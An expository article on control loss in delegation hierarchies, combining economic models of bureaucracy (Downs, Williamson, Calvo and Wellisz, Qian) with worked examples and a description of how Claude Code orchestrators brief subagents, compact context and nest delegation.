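# How instructions weaken and reports distort across the tiers of delegation hierarchies, in bureaucracies and in language-model agent systems

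## How a delegation hierarchy passes orders down and reports up

In a delegation hierarchy, a superior hands parts of a task to subordinates, who may hand parts on in turn. Ministries, armies and large firms work this way, as do some recent computer programs in which one language model splits a job among others. Each level is called a tier. A handoff occurs when one person or program passes an instruction or a report to the next, so a hierarchy of n tiers has n − 1 handoffs between top and bottom.

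An order that leaves the top of a hierarchy with five conditions may reach the bottom with two. This weakening is called attenuation. Reports sent back up tend to get shorter and sometimes make things look better than they are. Control loss is the share of the top tier's intentions that the bottom tier does not carry out. Economists have modelled it since the 1960s, and AI researchers have recently begun to measure similar losses between language models.

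### Why there are tiers

A manager can supervise only a limited number of people. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that every decision-maker has limited time for decisions, can consider only so many issues at once, and can absorb only so much data about any one problem. Downs did not measure these limits. A manager who spends an entire 40-hour week supervising ten subordinates, leaving no time for other work, has four hours for each. With a hundred subordinates, each gets 24 minutes.

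The number of subordinates who report to one superior is the span of control, written s. Suppose every superior has the same span and N people work in the bottom tier. Those N people need N/s superiors, who need N/s² superiors of their own, and so on until one person remains. Counting from the top instead, the tiers hold 1, s, s² people and so on, and tier n holds s^(n−1). Setting s^(n−1) equal to N and taking logarithms gives the number of tiers:

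n = log_s(N) + 1

For 10,000 workers, spans of 10 and 100 give very different organisations.

| Span of control | People in each tier, from the top | Tiers | Handoffs | Superiors in all | Most time per subordinate in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1; 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 1,111 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 1; 100; 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 101 | 24 minutes |

Real spans are uneven and the logarithm is rarely a whole number, so the formula, rounded up, is best read as the fewest tiers that a given maximum span allows. This minimum grows slowly with the number of workers. At a span of 10, going from 10,000 to 100,000 workers adds one tier.

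The wide span halves the number of handoffs but gives each subordinate a tenth of the attention. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much is lost at each handoff. The economist Oliver Williamson later used this loss to derive a limit on the size of firms. Downs holds that every bureau, his word for a large organisation whose output has no market price, must have a hierarchy, whether flat or tall. If he is right, a large organisation can reduce the number of handoffs but can't eliminate them.

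### Orders down, reports up

Orders pass down through the tiers and reports pass up. At each handoff, a message can lose content, gain content or change in meaning.

Suppose a city's safety director orders inspectors to check every restaurant for blocked fire exits by 1 June, and to give a written warning before closing a restaurant. If a district chief passes on the task and the date but forgets the warning requirement, that is an omission. If the chief also tells the inspectors to look at kitchen hygiene, that is an addition. If "blocked" becomes "locked" on the way down, the order is the same length but means something else, and an inspector will ignore an unlocked exit with a freezer in front of it.

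Reports change in the same ways on the way up. An inspector finds nine blocked exits, three of them for the second time. The district chief may report nine faults, leaving out that three were repeats. The chief may instead report that nine faults were found and fixed, though nobody has checked that they were fixed, or report a few minor faults, which changes the inspector's claim.

Some changes to orders and reports are necessary. An order has to gain detail as it descends, because the director's sentence contains no street names or timetable. Downs describes officials as working out the implications of an order for their own subordinates. A report has to shrink as it rises. If each of the 10,000 workers writes one page a week, and every superior in the five-tier organisation reads ten pages and writes one, then 1,000 pages leave the second tier from the bottom, 100 leave the next, and ten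 reach the top. The head reads one page for every thousand that the workers wrote. In the three-tier version, each middle manager has to read 100 pages, and 100 pages reach the head, who may not have time to read them.

Downs argues that under many common conditions, distortions accumulate with the number of levels and do not correct themselves. In a tall hierarchy, people at the top may therefore hold a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions, while most of what people at the bottom do may have nothing to do with what those at the top want. These are hypotheses, which Downs lists without measurements in a paper that condenses a book-length theory into a few pages.

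### Which losses would honest people also cause?

These losses can be sorted by whether they would remain if everyone in the chain were honest and shared the aim of those at the top. The test is to imagine replacing each official with a candid, loyal one who has the same working hours and page limit, and check whether the message would still arrive damaged.

Much of the damage would remain, because a superior who must compress ten pages into one has to leave things out however loyal he is. Wu and Gartner (2026), in *Context Cartography*, compare this to mapmaking. A mapmaker fitting a large territory onto a small surface can only choose which distortions to accept, and they argue that the same holds for any text that a language model must fit into limited space. They reason by analogy and run no experiment on the point. Their claim is also a little too strong, since ten pages that repeat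 one another can shrink to one without harm, though reports from ten different districts seldom repeat one another.

Bounded attention, the limit on how much a person or a model can read and use at once, causes loss even when the message is complete. The district chief may have overlooked the rule about written warnings because it was on page six and forty other orders arrived that day. Loss can also come from an honest sender who misjudges what the receiver needs. Wu and Gartner describe how this happens in software, where one agent's summary leaves out a distinction that another agent depends on, and the receiver gets text that reads well but misleads.

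Slant is distortion that serves the sender's interests, such as the report of "minor faults" from a chief who hopes for promotion. It does not pass the test, because it disappears once the chief is honest and wants what the director wants. The test needs both conditions because self-seeking is not the only source of slant. Downs's types of official include climbers, who want power, income and prestige, and zealots, who are loyal to a narrow policy and seek power partly to advance it. A zealot may slant a report with no thought of a pay rise, because his aim differs from the director's.

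The test is hard to apply because a chief protecting himself and a chief with only one line to fill could both write "minor faults". The direction of the errors across many reports is better evidence than any single report, since a tired summariser has no particular reason to err in his own favour. The causes also mix, because a sender who must cut nine pages out of ten can choose cuts that protect him.

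Slant and compression still call for different remedies. Better incentives can reduce slant, but a one-page summary of a ten-page report must still leave things out. The difference matters even more when language models take over the work of the middle tiers. A model has no career to protect, so if career motives caused all the loss, a hierarchy of models would pass messages on intact. Models may slant messages for other reasons, but they certainly compress them, and they can read only a limited amount.

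### An orchestrator and its subagents

In a language-model agent system, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. The orchestrator tells each subagent what to do in a text called the brief, and the subagent does its part and returns a result. Claude Code, a programming tool in which the language model Claude reads files, runs commands and edits code for a user, works this way.

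A language model delegates work because it can process only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, gives the window as 1 million tokens for most of its recent models. That is enough for several long books, but a working session fills it because every file the model opens stays there. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares a subagent to a browser tab, a place to follow up a side question without losing the main thread.

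According to Anthropic, a delegation begins when Claude, the orchestrator in the main conversation, writes a brief that summarises the task. The subagent starts with a fresh context window, which holds the brief, the subagent's own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. The window does not hold the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has already read. If the user mentioned an hour ago that the database is not the problem, the subagent has this information only if the brief repeats it. The subagent then searches, reads and runs commands in its own window. When it finishes, the orchestrator by default receives only a summary and a little metadata.

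Some instructions are deliberately left out on the way down. Two built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, skip the project's instruction files to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that the main conversation still has those rules when it reads the results. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach the subagent, such as an order to ignore a certain directory.

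Reports can greatly reduce how much an orchestrator has to read. Suppose an orchestrator with a window of 1 million tokens has twenty subagents, each of which reads 100,000 tokens and reports back in 2,000. Together they read 2 million tokens, twice what the window can hold, but their reports take up only 40,000, or 4 per cent of it. Like the head of a bureaucracy, the orchestrator reads a small fraction of what its subordinates handle. It also has something like a span of control, a limit on how many subagents it can manage, since Anthropic warns that detailed results from many subagents can use up much of the main window.

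Claude Code keeps a subagent's record, the full trace of what it saw and did, after the subagent has reported. The program stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and the orchestrator can usually resume a finished subagent with its whole history and send it a further question. This lets the orchestrator follow up on details the summary left out, but only if something in the summary prompts it to.

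Long tasks add another kind of compression, called compaction. When a context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the agent's working history with a structured summary, then reopens up to five recently modified files. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only a pointer to the file's location. Rules for particular folders are summarized along with everything else and reload when the agent next opens a matching file. Compaction is in effect a handoff from an agent to its later self. Subagents go through it too, so a subagent's final report may rest partly on a summary of its own earlier work. Wu and Gartner distinguish compaction that first archives the original from compaction that does not, because without an archive the agent can't recover what it dropped.

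Claude Code can also avoid most of the loss on the way down by forking. A fork is a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, so the orchestrator doesn't have to work out what background to pass on. Anthropic (2026) turned forking on by default in August. But only the fork's final result comes back, so its report is as condensed as any other subagent's.

### Subagents that start subagents

Subagents can now delegate to subagents of their own. Anthropic (2026) introduced this in Claude Code in June, with a cap of five levels to prevent runaway trees of subagents. On 21 July the company switched nesting off by default, and three days later it restored it with a limit of three layers below the main conversation, which is still the default. A subagent in the lowest layer can't delegate, so it does the work itself. Anthropic also reported in July that it had made agents less likely to pass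 their entire task to another subagent, which adds a handoff without dividing any work. OpenClaw, another agent program, allows a depth of five by default, and five active subagents under any one agent.

The formula for tiers does not explain this depth. Claude Code runs at most 20 subagents at once by default, and if an orchestrator can handle 20 directly, log_20(20) + 1 gives only two tiers. In Anthropic's example, a subagent that reviews code starts another subagent to verify each problem it finds. The verifiers report to the reviewer, and in an ordinary interactive session only the reviewer's summary reaches the main conversation. The extra layers save space in the orchestrator's context window by adding a round of compression.

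The human user is also a tier. Even when a user picks a subagent by name, the request goes to Claude, which writes the brief. With three layers of subagents below the main conversation, a user's instruction passes through four handoffs to reach the bottom, as many as in an organisation of 10,000 workers with a span of ten.

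## Models of control loss and the limit on hierarchy size

In a lecture published in 1966, the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that almost all organisations give their decision-makers false images of the world. The larger and more authoritarian the organisation, he said, the better the chance that the people at the top are working in "purely imaginary worlds". He thought this might be the most basic reason why organisations eventually stop gaining from growth. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, developed the remark into a model of how many tiers a firm should have.

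Economists needed a reason for firms to stop growing because managers' pay does not provide one. Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* recounts Beckmann's 1960 result that the cost of managers grows roughly in line with the size of the firm, provided that spans stay above some minimum and pay does not rise too steeply from tier to tier. A firm with ten times the workers then has about ten times the management bill and ten times the output, so on these assumptions it never has a reason to stop growing.

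### Why loyal employees lose control too

When the head of a firm adds a tier to take on more workers, news from the shop floor has to pass through one more handoff. Williamson expected every handoff to degrade the news somewhat, based on experiments in which people retold a passage along a chain. The head was already fully occupied before the expansion, so to follow the new units, the head has to give up some detail about the old ones and knows less about each unit. With more subordinates, the head also gives each of them less detailed instructions, which pass through an extra person.

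Williamson uses the term "control loss" for all of this damage. He gives two causes, neither of which requires anyone to be selfish. He says control loss will exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", meaning that every subordinate wants what the superior wants, and that it is worse when they want different things.

Downs had reached a similar conclusion in a 1966 book. Under his Law of Diminishing Control, the larger an organisation becomes, the less control people at the top have over what it does. The law doesn't specify how fast control weakens or whether the loss ever outweighs the benefits of growth. Given a few numbers, one can work out both from Williamson's model.

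### Williamson's model, step by step

The central parameter is compliance, α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is 0.9, a tenth of what the superior wanted is lost at each handoff.

*Output.* Only the bottom tier makes anything. With n tiers and a span of control of s, that tier has s^(n−1) workers. Each would produce θ units if everything they did served the aims of the top. But the top's intentions have to survive n − 1 handoffs, and a fraction α gets through each time, so only α^(n−1) of each worker's effort counts. Output is therefore

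Q = θ(αs)^(n−1)

Production workers earn w0, and people in each higher tier earn β times as much as those one tier below, where β is greater than 1. In a hierarchy with n tiers and a span of s, tier i, counting from the top, has s^(i−1) people who each earn w0·β^(n−i). The total wage bill is w0(s^n − β^n)/(s − β). Williamson drops β^n, which is tiny compared with s^n because the span is usually much larger than β, and this leaves w0·s^n/(s − β).

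*Net revenue.* The firm sells each unit at price P and spends r per unit on materials and other costs apart from wages. Setting θ to 1, its revenue minus its costs is

P(αs)^(n−1) − w0·s^n/(s − β) − r(αs)^(n−1)

Dividing profit by the number of production workers gives (P − r)α^(n−1) − w0·s/(s − β). The wage term does not depend on n, which is Beckmann's result, but the revenue term shrinks with every tier. A new tier therefore multiplies the number of workers by s but cuts the profit on each, and eventually that cut outweighs the gain from having more workers.

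*The best number of tiers.* To find it, treat n as if it could take any value and set the derivative of net revenue to zero:

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1)·ln(αs) = w0·s^n·ln(s)/(s − β)

Rearranging gives the share of the top's intentions that reaches the bottom tier when profit is highest:

α^(n−1) = [w0/(P − r)] × [s/(s − β)] × [ln(s)/ln(αs)]

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n* = 1 + (1/ln α)[ln(w0/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(αs))]

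This is a maximum because the second derivative there equals the left-hand side of the first equation multiplied by ln α, which is negative when α is below 1. The formula also requires αs to be greater than 1, since otherwise each extra tier would reduce output.

The best number of tiers rises as α gets closer to 1, as spans widen and as workers become cheaper relative to what they bring in. It falls as the pay gap between tiers grows. If α were 1, a profitable firm could grow forever, so in the model only control loss limits its size.

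Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a review of this literature, points out that Williamson's model doesn't explain where α comes from. Williamson motivates α with garbled messages, but the algebra would be the same if α reflected laziness or self-interest.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose spans are 10 and pay rises by half with each tier, so β is 1.5. A production worker costs 50 a day and would bring in 100 a day after materials if all of the work served the top's goals, so w0/(P − r) is 0.5. With α at 0.9, the results for hierarchies of different heights are as follows.

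| Tiers | Production workers | Share of the top's intentions that reaches them | Daily revenue after materials | Daily wages, all tiers | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 72,900 | 58,794 | 14,106 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | 656,100 | 588,191 | 67,909 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | 5,904,900 | 5,882,286 | 22,614 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 53,144,100 | 58,823,429 | −5,679,329 |

The formula gives an n* of 5.6. The number of tiers must be whole, so the owner should choose five, which gives the firm 10,000 workers. Adding a sixth tier would multiply the number of workers by ten but cut profit to a third, and adding a seventh would ruin the firm.

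The answer depends heavily on α.

| α | Best number of tiers, n* | Production workers at n* | Share of the top's intentions that reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.9 | about 83 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | about 39,000 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 10.9 | about 8 billion | 60% |

At α = 0.95, the ideal firm would employ roughly everyone alive. This result is absurd partly because the model fixes the price, while a real firm would run out of customers long before that. But the ideal size is still sensitive to α at lower values, and nobody can measure α to within a few hundredths. The model therefore explains why a limit exists much better than it predicts where the limit is. If α falls below about 0.39 in this example, the best number of tiers is one, which means no hierarchy.

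The last column shows that nearly the same share of the top's intentions reaches the bottom in all three firms, although their handoffs differ greatly in quality. A firm with good handoffs grows by adding tiers until control loss has used up most of the profit on each worker. If a survey found that large and small firms both carried out about 60 per cent of their leaders' intentions, it would therefore be weak evidence of how well either kind passes on messages.

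### Wide spans or many tiers

So far the span has been fixed. With 10,000 workers, a span of 10 means four handoffs and a span of 100 means two. If α is 0.9 at a span of 10, then 66 per cent of the top's intentions reach the bottom. The flatter organisation loses less control only if its α is above 0.81, because 0.81² equals 0.9⁴. An α that high is doubtful when each subordinate gets a tenth as much of their manager's attention.

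Williamson built this trade-off into a second version of the model, in which α falls as the span s widens, according to α = exp(−k·s²) for some constant k. Mookherjee reports that in this version larger firms have more tiers and narrower spans. In the worked example, if k is set so that a span of 10 gives an α of 0.9, a span of 5 gives an α of 0.974. With 100 workers, the profit per worker is 22.2 a day at a span of 10 and 21.3 at a span of 5, so the wider span is more profitable because it needs fewer managers. With 10,000 workers, the profits per worker are 6.8 and 14.6, so the narrower span is more profitable. (These figures let the number of tiers be a fraction.) At a given span, managers cost about the same per production worker whatever the size of the firm, but a larger firm has more handoffs, so it gains more from careful supervision.

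Mookherjee warns that the result seems to depend on the particular formula for α. Other costs also affect the best span. Williamson gives every superior the same span, but *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* concludes that spans should widen toward the bottom of the hierarchy. Its model weighs wages against decision delays and leaves out control loss.

### Do the losses really compound?

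Williamson's limit rests on the assumption that losses multiply from tier to tier and that nobody further down systematically repairs them. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends this assumption with an example. If 90 per cent of an order gets through one handoff and 95 per cent of what remains gets through the next, then 85.5 per cent gets through both. The part that the first subordinate misunderstood is unlikely to reach the second intact.

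In 1980 Marris and Mueller denied that control loss limits the size of a hierarchy. They modelled the message received at each level as b times the message from the level above, plus a random error. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller claimed that errors add up in proportion to the length of the chain instead of compounding, and that effective monitoring could bring b below one, which led them to conclude that organisations can grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call the idea of proportional errors illogical, because a constant rate of loss can only damage what is still undamaged. They also object that a b below one would require a copy to be more faithful to the original than the original is to itself.

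The dispute about proportional errors matters less than it seems. With a 5 per cent loss at each handoff, the total loss after four handoffs is 18.5 per cent if losses compound and 20 per cent if they add. After ten, the totals are about 40 and 50 per cent. Adding the losses gives the larger total, so that assumption can't be what allows a firm to grow forever.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are right about a chain in which each person has only the previous person's version, because nobody in it has anything to correct that version against. Their argument is weaker where a subordinate has another source, such as a channel that bypasses the middle tiers. An inspector who receives a garbled order about fire exits, for example, may be able to correct it from knowledge of the fire code. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that cross-checks and extra sources of information can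 raise α, but they deny that it can ever reach 1.

### When control loss comes from shirking

Many economists after Williamson suspected that idleness was a more important source of control loss than misunderstanding. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modeled a firm in which idleness is the only cause of control loss and found that it need not limit the firm's size.

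In Mookherjee's account of their model, workers and supervisors are identical people who like pay and dislike effort, and each chooses what fraction of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates and report honestly what they find. The more time a subordinate gets, the more likely the firm is to learn how long that person worked. If the firm has checked on someone, it pays only for the hours worked. Otherwise it pays for the full week. Supervisors are also tempted to slack off, so they need supervisors too, up to the owner.

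A firm whose owner supervises everyone personally soon reaches its best size. Each extra worker reduces the supervision everyone gets, and workers who don't expect to be checked do very little and still collect a full week's pay.

Suppose that this best size is ten workers, who each work 80 per cent of the week, bring in 80 a day and cost 60. The owner makes 200 a day, compared with the 100 that the owner could make by doing production work alone. Now the owner hires ten supervisors on the same terms and watches them as closely as before, so they also work 80 per cent of the week. Each supervisor can therefore watch eight people as closely as the full-time owner watched ten. The firm now has 80 production workers, who bring in 6,400 a day, and a wage bill of 5,400 for 90 people, so its profit rises to 1,000. Adding another tier of supervisors in the same way gives 640 production workers and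 a profit of 7,400.

Calvo and Wellisz show that the owner can keep adding tiers without limit, as long as the one-supervisor firm makes more than the owner could make alone. Each tier gets the same pay and has the same chance of being checked, so slackness doesn't compound. Workers at the bottom waste a fifth of their time whether the firm has ten of them or ten million.

The result depends on employees not knowing when they will be watched, because if they know, they work only at those times. Getting half a week of work from each worker then takes half a week of supervision, someone must watch each supervisor for just as long, and so on up to the owner. An owner who supervises full time can therefore have at most two half-time workers, however many tiers there are. Mookherjee adds that making even part of the supervision random allows unlimited growth again, because one supervisor can then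 keep several people working.

Other economists have tested whether the result depends on the details of the model. Mookherjee describes two later models, one by Datta and one by Tsumagari, in which nobody can observe a supervisor's effort directly. In Datta's, the firm judges supervisors by the output of the workers under them. In Tsumagari's, supervisors have overlapping territories, so the firm can compare their reports and grow wider instead of taller. Under plausible conditions, neither model limits the firm's size. Datta also sketches a case with a limit, in which supervisors and workers collude to hide shirking and audits become less likely to expose them as the firm gets taller.

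Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss Calvo and Wellisz's result, saying that it survives only with the help of "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White (1981) refuted it mathematically in a four-page reply, *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. Their dismissal seems too strong, because the proof in Mookherjee's review holds under its stated assumptions, and the arithmetic above follows the same steps. Whatever Camacho and White found wrong in the original article, the assumptions are a more promising target for criticism.

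Their stronger objection is that economists such as Calvo and Wellisz equate control with effort, when control also requires directing that effort. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, every order is clear and every supervisor's findings reach the employer intact, so workers do too little but never do the wrong thing. The model therefore leaves out the unintentional losses of control that Williamson started from.

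Adding those losses back restores the limit on size. If 5 per cent of the top's intentions are lost at each handoff in the example firm, while everyone works as hard as before, the daily profit is 160 with ten workers, 376 with 80 and only 98 with 640. With 5,120 workers, the firm loses more than 17,000 a day. These losses grow with every tier, unlike the loss from shirking, which is a fixed amount per worker however many tiers the firm has.

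### Effort, pay and tiers together

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, tried to combine the two approaches. Williamson fixes the pay scale and the compliance parameter in advance, but Qian derives effort, wages, spans of control and the number of tiers from a single optimization problem.

The monitoring differs slightly from Calvo and Wellisz's. In Mookherjee's account, a superior with s subordinates checks each with probability 1/s, and an employee caught working less than the agreed amount gets no pay. An employee who does the work earns the wage minus the cost of the effort, while one who does nothing still earns the wage if no check comes. Working is the better choice only if the wage is at least s times the cost of the effort, so doubling the number of subordinates doubles the wage the firm must offer.

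Qian's production function restores the compounding found in Williamson's model. The revenue from a worker depends on that worker's effort multiplied by the effort of every superior, so a manager who exerts little effort reduces the output of everyone below. In the optimal hierarchy, effort and pay both rise toward the top. If the firm expands without better technology, workers at the bottom exert less effort and earn less, while top managers work harder and earn more.

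Reviewers disagree about whether Qian's model has a limit on size. Mookherjee finds one when effort can vary and no wage can induce full effort. Everyone then works at less than full effort, the shortfalls compound, and revenue falls toward zero as tiers are added. If people can only work fully or not at all, everyone works fully and there is no limit. Goubko and Mishin read Qian as proving that profit always rises with size, though by less and less, and therefore that control loss cannot stop growth.

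The disagreement may stem from how the models treat wages. Multiplying the shortfalls drives revenue per worker toward zero, but the number of workers also grows, so total revenue need not fall. Growth becomes unprofitable only if wages fall more slowly than revenue per worker. In Qian's hierarchy, wages at the bottom fall as the firm expands, while in Williamson's model they are fixed at w0.

Mookherjee's more basic objection is that nothing in Qian's model explains why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the effort of the people supervised. Perhaps managers do other useful things, but the model leaves them out. Williamson's original story suggests, for example, that a manager who works less hard may also write vaguer orders and read reports less carefully, which would damage the work of diligent subordinates.

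Self-interest can also limit a firm's size through private information rather than idleness. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models managers who know more than the owner about what the firm can do and profit from it. The owner can recover some of that profit by paying them less than the full value of what they add, but this makes the firm less efficient. The inefficiency depends partly on the length of the hierarchy, and the cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size. A limit on size therefore doesn't show whether the losses behind it are honest or selfish.

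Not every model with compounding losses limits the size of the firm. Goubko and Mishin's model multiplies the efforts of all the managers above a worker, as Qian's does, and assumes that managers pass on what they observe without distortion. Whether the firm can grow forever then depends on how fast a manager's cost rises with the size of the unit they manage. If the cost rises more than in proportion, the firm has a best size. If it rises less than in proportion, the firm may not have one. Goubko and Mishin consider both cases realistic.

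### Can control collapse over time?

All these models leave out time, so a firm with an α of 0.9 this year has the same α next year. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a single handoff between a boss and a worker to find out what happens when the same people exchange orders and reports for a long time.

The model's conditions are deliberately favourable. The boss's orders are as good as her information allows, the worker is honest and obedient, and the world around them never changes. In each cycle, the boss gives orders and asks for the information she will need for the next one. The quality of both depends on her knowledge, which starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small amount of random noise garbles every message. The worker answers the question as he understood it and adds unrequested information worth 0.003 on the same scale. The boss then uses his answer to write the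 next orders and question.

In an early version, the quality of the worker's answer was proportional to the quality of the question. Control went up and down but never collapsed, which the authors thought unrealistic. They then raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. With this change, control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 periods, suddenly, permanently and at unpredictable times. In the other two, it stayed high for all 100 periods but collapsed when the simulation ran longer.

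This happens because, ignoring the noise, information of quality x becomes x^1.2 + 0.003 a cycle later. A boss with information of quality 0.990 moves up to 0.991 and recovers. A boss at 0.980 drops to 0.979, asks a slightly worse question, gets a slightly worse answer, and keeps declining until almost no information is left. The tipping point is at about 0.985, and noise has to push the pair below it only once to start this decline.

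The paper concludes from this that every organisation will eventually become uncontrollable, in the sense that its head will know too little even to diagnose what is wrong. The simulation does not support a claim that strong, because the collapse comes from the exponent of 1.2 and the tiny amount of information that the worker volunteers. If the worker volunteered 0.1 instead of 0.003, the pair would recover from any setback, given noise of at most 2 per cent per message, the maximum in the printed program. The plotted runs probably came from other settings, because the printed program averages 100 trials for each run, which would blur sudden collapses at random times into a smooth decline.

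The paper acknowledges that its model "does not prove anything" and that nobody can directly falsify a claim about what happens eventually. The model does make precise a plausible mechanism in which a superior who has lost touch asks the wrong questions, so even honest answers don't correct her understanding.

### What the evidence can show

Estimating α directly would require comparing what the top wanted with what each tier below it did, in many firms. Few people have tried anything close. Most of the evidence concerns the predicted consequence, that large firms should perform worse because of their size.

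In his doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2002) tested this using 1998 data on the 784 largest manufacturing firms in the United States. He used Williamson's later and broader theory, in which large firms suffer from four problems: specialisation harms the working atmosphere, managers become insulated from the outside world, employment contracts give weak incentives, and communication becomes distorted as it passes through the hierarchy. He tested the theory with structural equation models, which estimate several linked relationships at once, including ones between quantities that nobody can observe directly.

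The results fitted the theory. Larger firms had more of these bureaucratic problems, which were associated with slower growth and lower profits. Larger firms also gained from economies of scale. Firms did better if they had separate divisions run much like independent businesses, or if they used highly specialised assets. Canbäck argues that these influences tend to cancel out, which would explain why firm size alone predicts performance so poorly.

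This gives Williamson's 1967 model some support, but only indirectly. Communication distortion is only one of the four problems, and the one closest to honest loss, while weak incentives are closer to what Calvo and Wellisz studied. A link between the combined problems and poor performance can't show which problem matters most or give a value for α. The data also come from a single period, so they compare large firms with less large ones and do not follow any firm as it adds tiers. They also leave out firms that grew too big and failed before 1998, though Canbäck adjusts some of his estimates for this.

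Williamson also notes that no American business at the time had more than ten levels or, by his count, more than a million employees. Walmart and Amazon each have more than a million today. The limit on levels seems to fit Williamson's theory, but it also fits almost any other theory in which tiers are costly.

*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* came closer to measuring the handoffs themselves, using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare how much control people exercised at successive levels. Control over output, which means judging people by their results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control over behaviour, which means supervising how people do their work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The paper attributes this to local conditions, since how closely a manager needs to watch people depends on the job.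 Some of the inconsistency may therefore be sensible adaptation rather than loss.

If so, a single α for a whole organisation leaves out a lot, because an organisation can pass a target or a budget down almost perfectly and lose nearly everything else. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a United Nations soil survey that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. The local government had not provided the vehicles it had promised, so the surveyors ran out of desk work after a few months. Two or three years later they were still there, and the project went on spending its budget until the money ran out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that planning and accounts were probably in perfect order, and that nobody at the top knew there were no surveys.

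## How orders lose content on the way down through a public agency

The soil survey in Sierra Leone kept its budget and its paperwork but lost its purpose. Scholars of public administration who have tried to explain how this happens in government agencies begin with the order itself. Someone has to make a general order specific before anyone can carry it out.

### Making a general order specific

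*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early article on how governments carry out their decisions, treats turning a decision into operational terms as part of implementation. Every tier of a hierarchy does some of this work, and each detail a tier chooses can move the order away from what the people at the top meant.

Suppose the safety director orders a check of every restaurant for blocked fire exits by 1 June, and the order passes through three people. A deputy has to decide what counts as a restaurant. The city's list of licensed restaurants leaves out hotel dining rooms, but a better list would take until June to compile, so the deputy uses the existing one. A district chief decides when the visits take place. The inspectors work office hours, so the chief sends them in the morning, before deliveries have piled up in the corridors. An inspector decides what "blocked" means, and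 approves an exit with a trolley in front of it because one push would clear the way.

All three choices are reasonable, and none breaks the order. But the director wanted to know whether diners could get out in a fire. On 1 June the director has a complete set of inspections that left out the hotels and were done when the other restaurants were at their safest. Candid and loyal officials would have produced the same result, because the order left open questions that somebody had to answer. They could have asked the director, but a director who answers every such question ends up doing the whole agency's thinking. *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy, 1985) quotes a passage from Downs's 1967 book saying that top officials must always delegate some of their powers.

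Downs argues that as officials work out what an order means for their subordinates, they also interpret it to suit their own interests, their section of the bureau or a policy they hold sacred. The deputy may have picked the short list because hotel owners have influential friends. A chief who has campaigned for years about kitchen hygiene may decide that a proper check of a restaurant obviously includes the kitchen. Such bias is hard to prove, because the order did need interpreting and an honest official could often have chosen the same reading.

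More detailed orders would leave less room for this. Downs considers extensive rules a rational response to a bureau's problems with decisions and communication. But every condition added to an order is one more thing that a tier can drop or garble.

### Long chains and complicated orders

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the United States Foreign Service, compared an agency to the children's game "whispering down the lane", in which each player whispers to the next what the last one said. Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, writing for Econlib, quote his claim that error increases exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

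A small calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose an order has m conditions, and each condition has a probability p of getting through any one handoff unharmed, whatever happens to the others. The chance that the whole order reaches the bottom of n tiers intact is then

p^(m(n−1))

The exponent is the number of conditions times the number of handoffs, so doubling either lowers the chances equally. With p at 0.98, the chances are as follows.

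| Conditions in the order | Chance that all arrive, 3 tiers | Chance that all arrive, 5 tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 82% | 67% |
| 10 | 67% | 45% |

On average, 92 per cent of an order's conditions survive five tiers, however many conditions it has. That average matters when the parts of the order are independent. If an order lists ten buildings to paint and one is dropped, nine tenths of the work still gets done. The lower figure in the table matters when the parts depend on one another, because losing one can ruin the rest. If inspectors close restaurants without giving the written warning the order called for, a court may reopen them all.

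Tullock uses "exponentially" loosely. In this calculation, the chance that an order arrives intact shrinks exponentially, while the chance of an error grows roughly in proportion to m(n−1) at first and then levels off, because it can't exceed 1. The comparison with whispering is also a little unfair, because officials can forward the director's memo word for word. Forwarding removes the errors of retelling, but it doesn't settle whether a hotel dining room counts as a restaurant, and it gives the inspector more to read.

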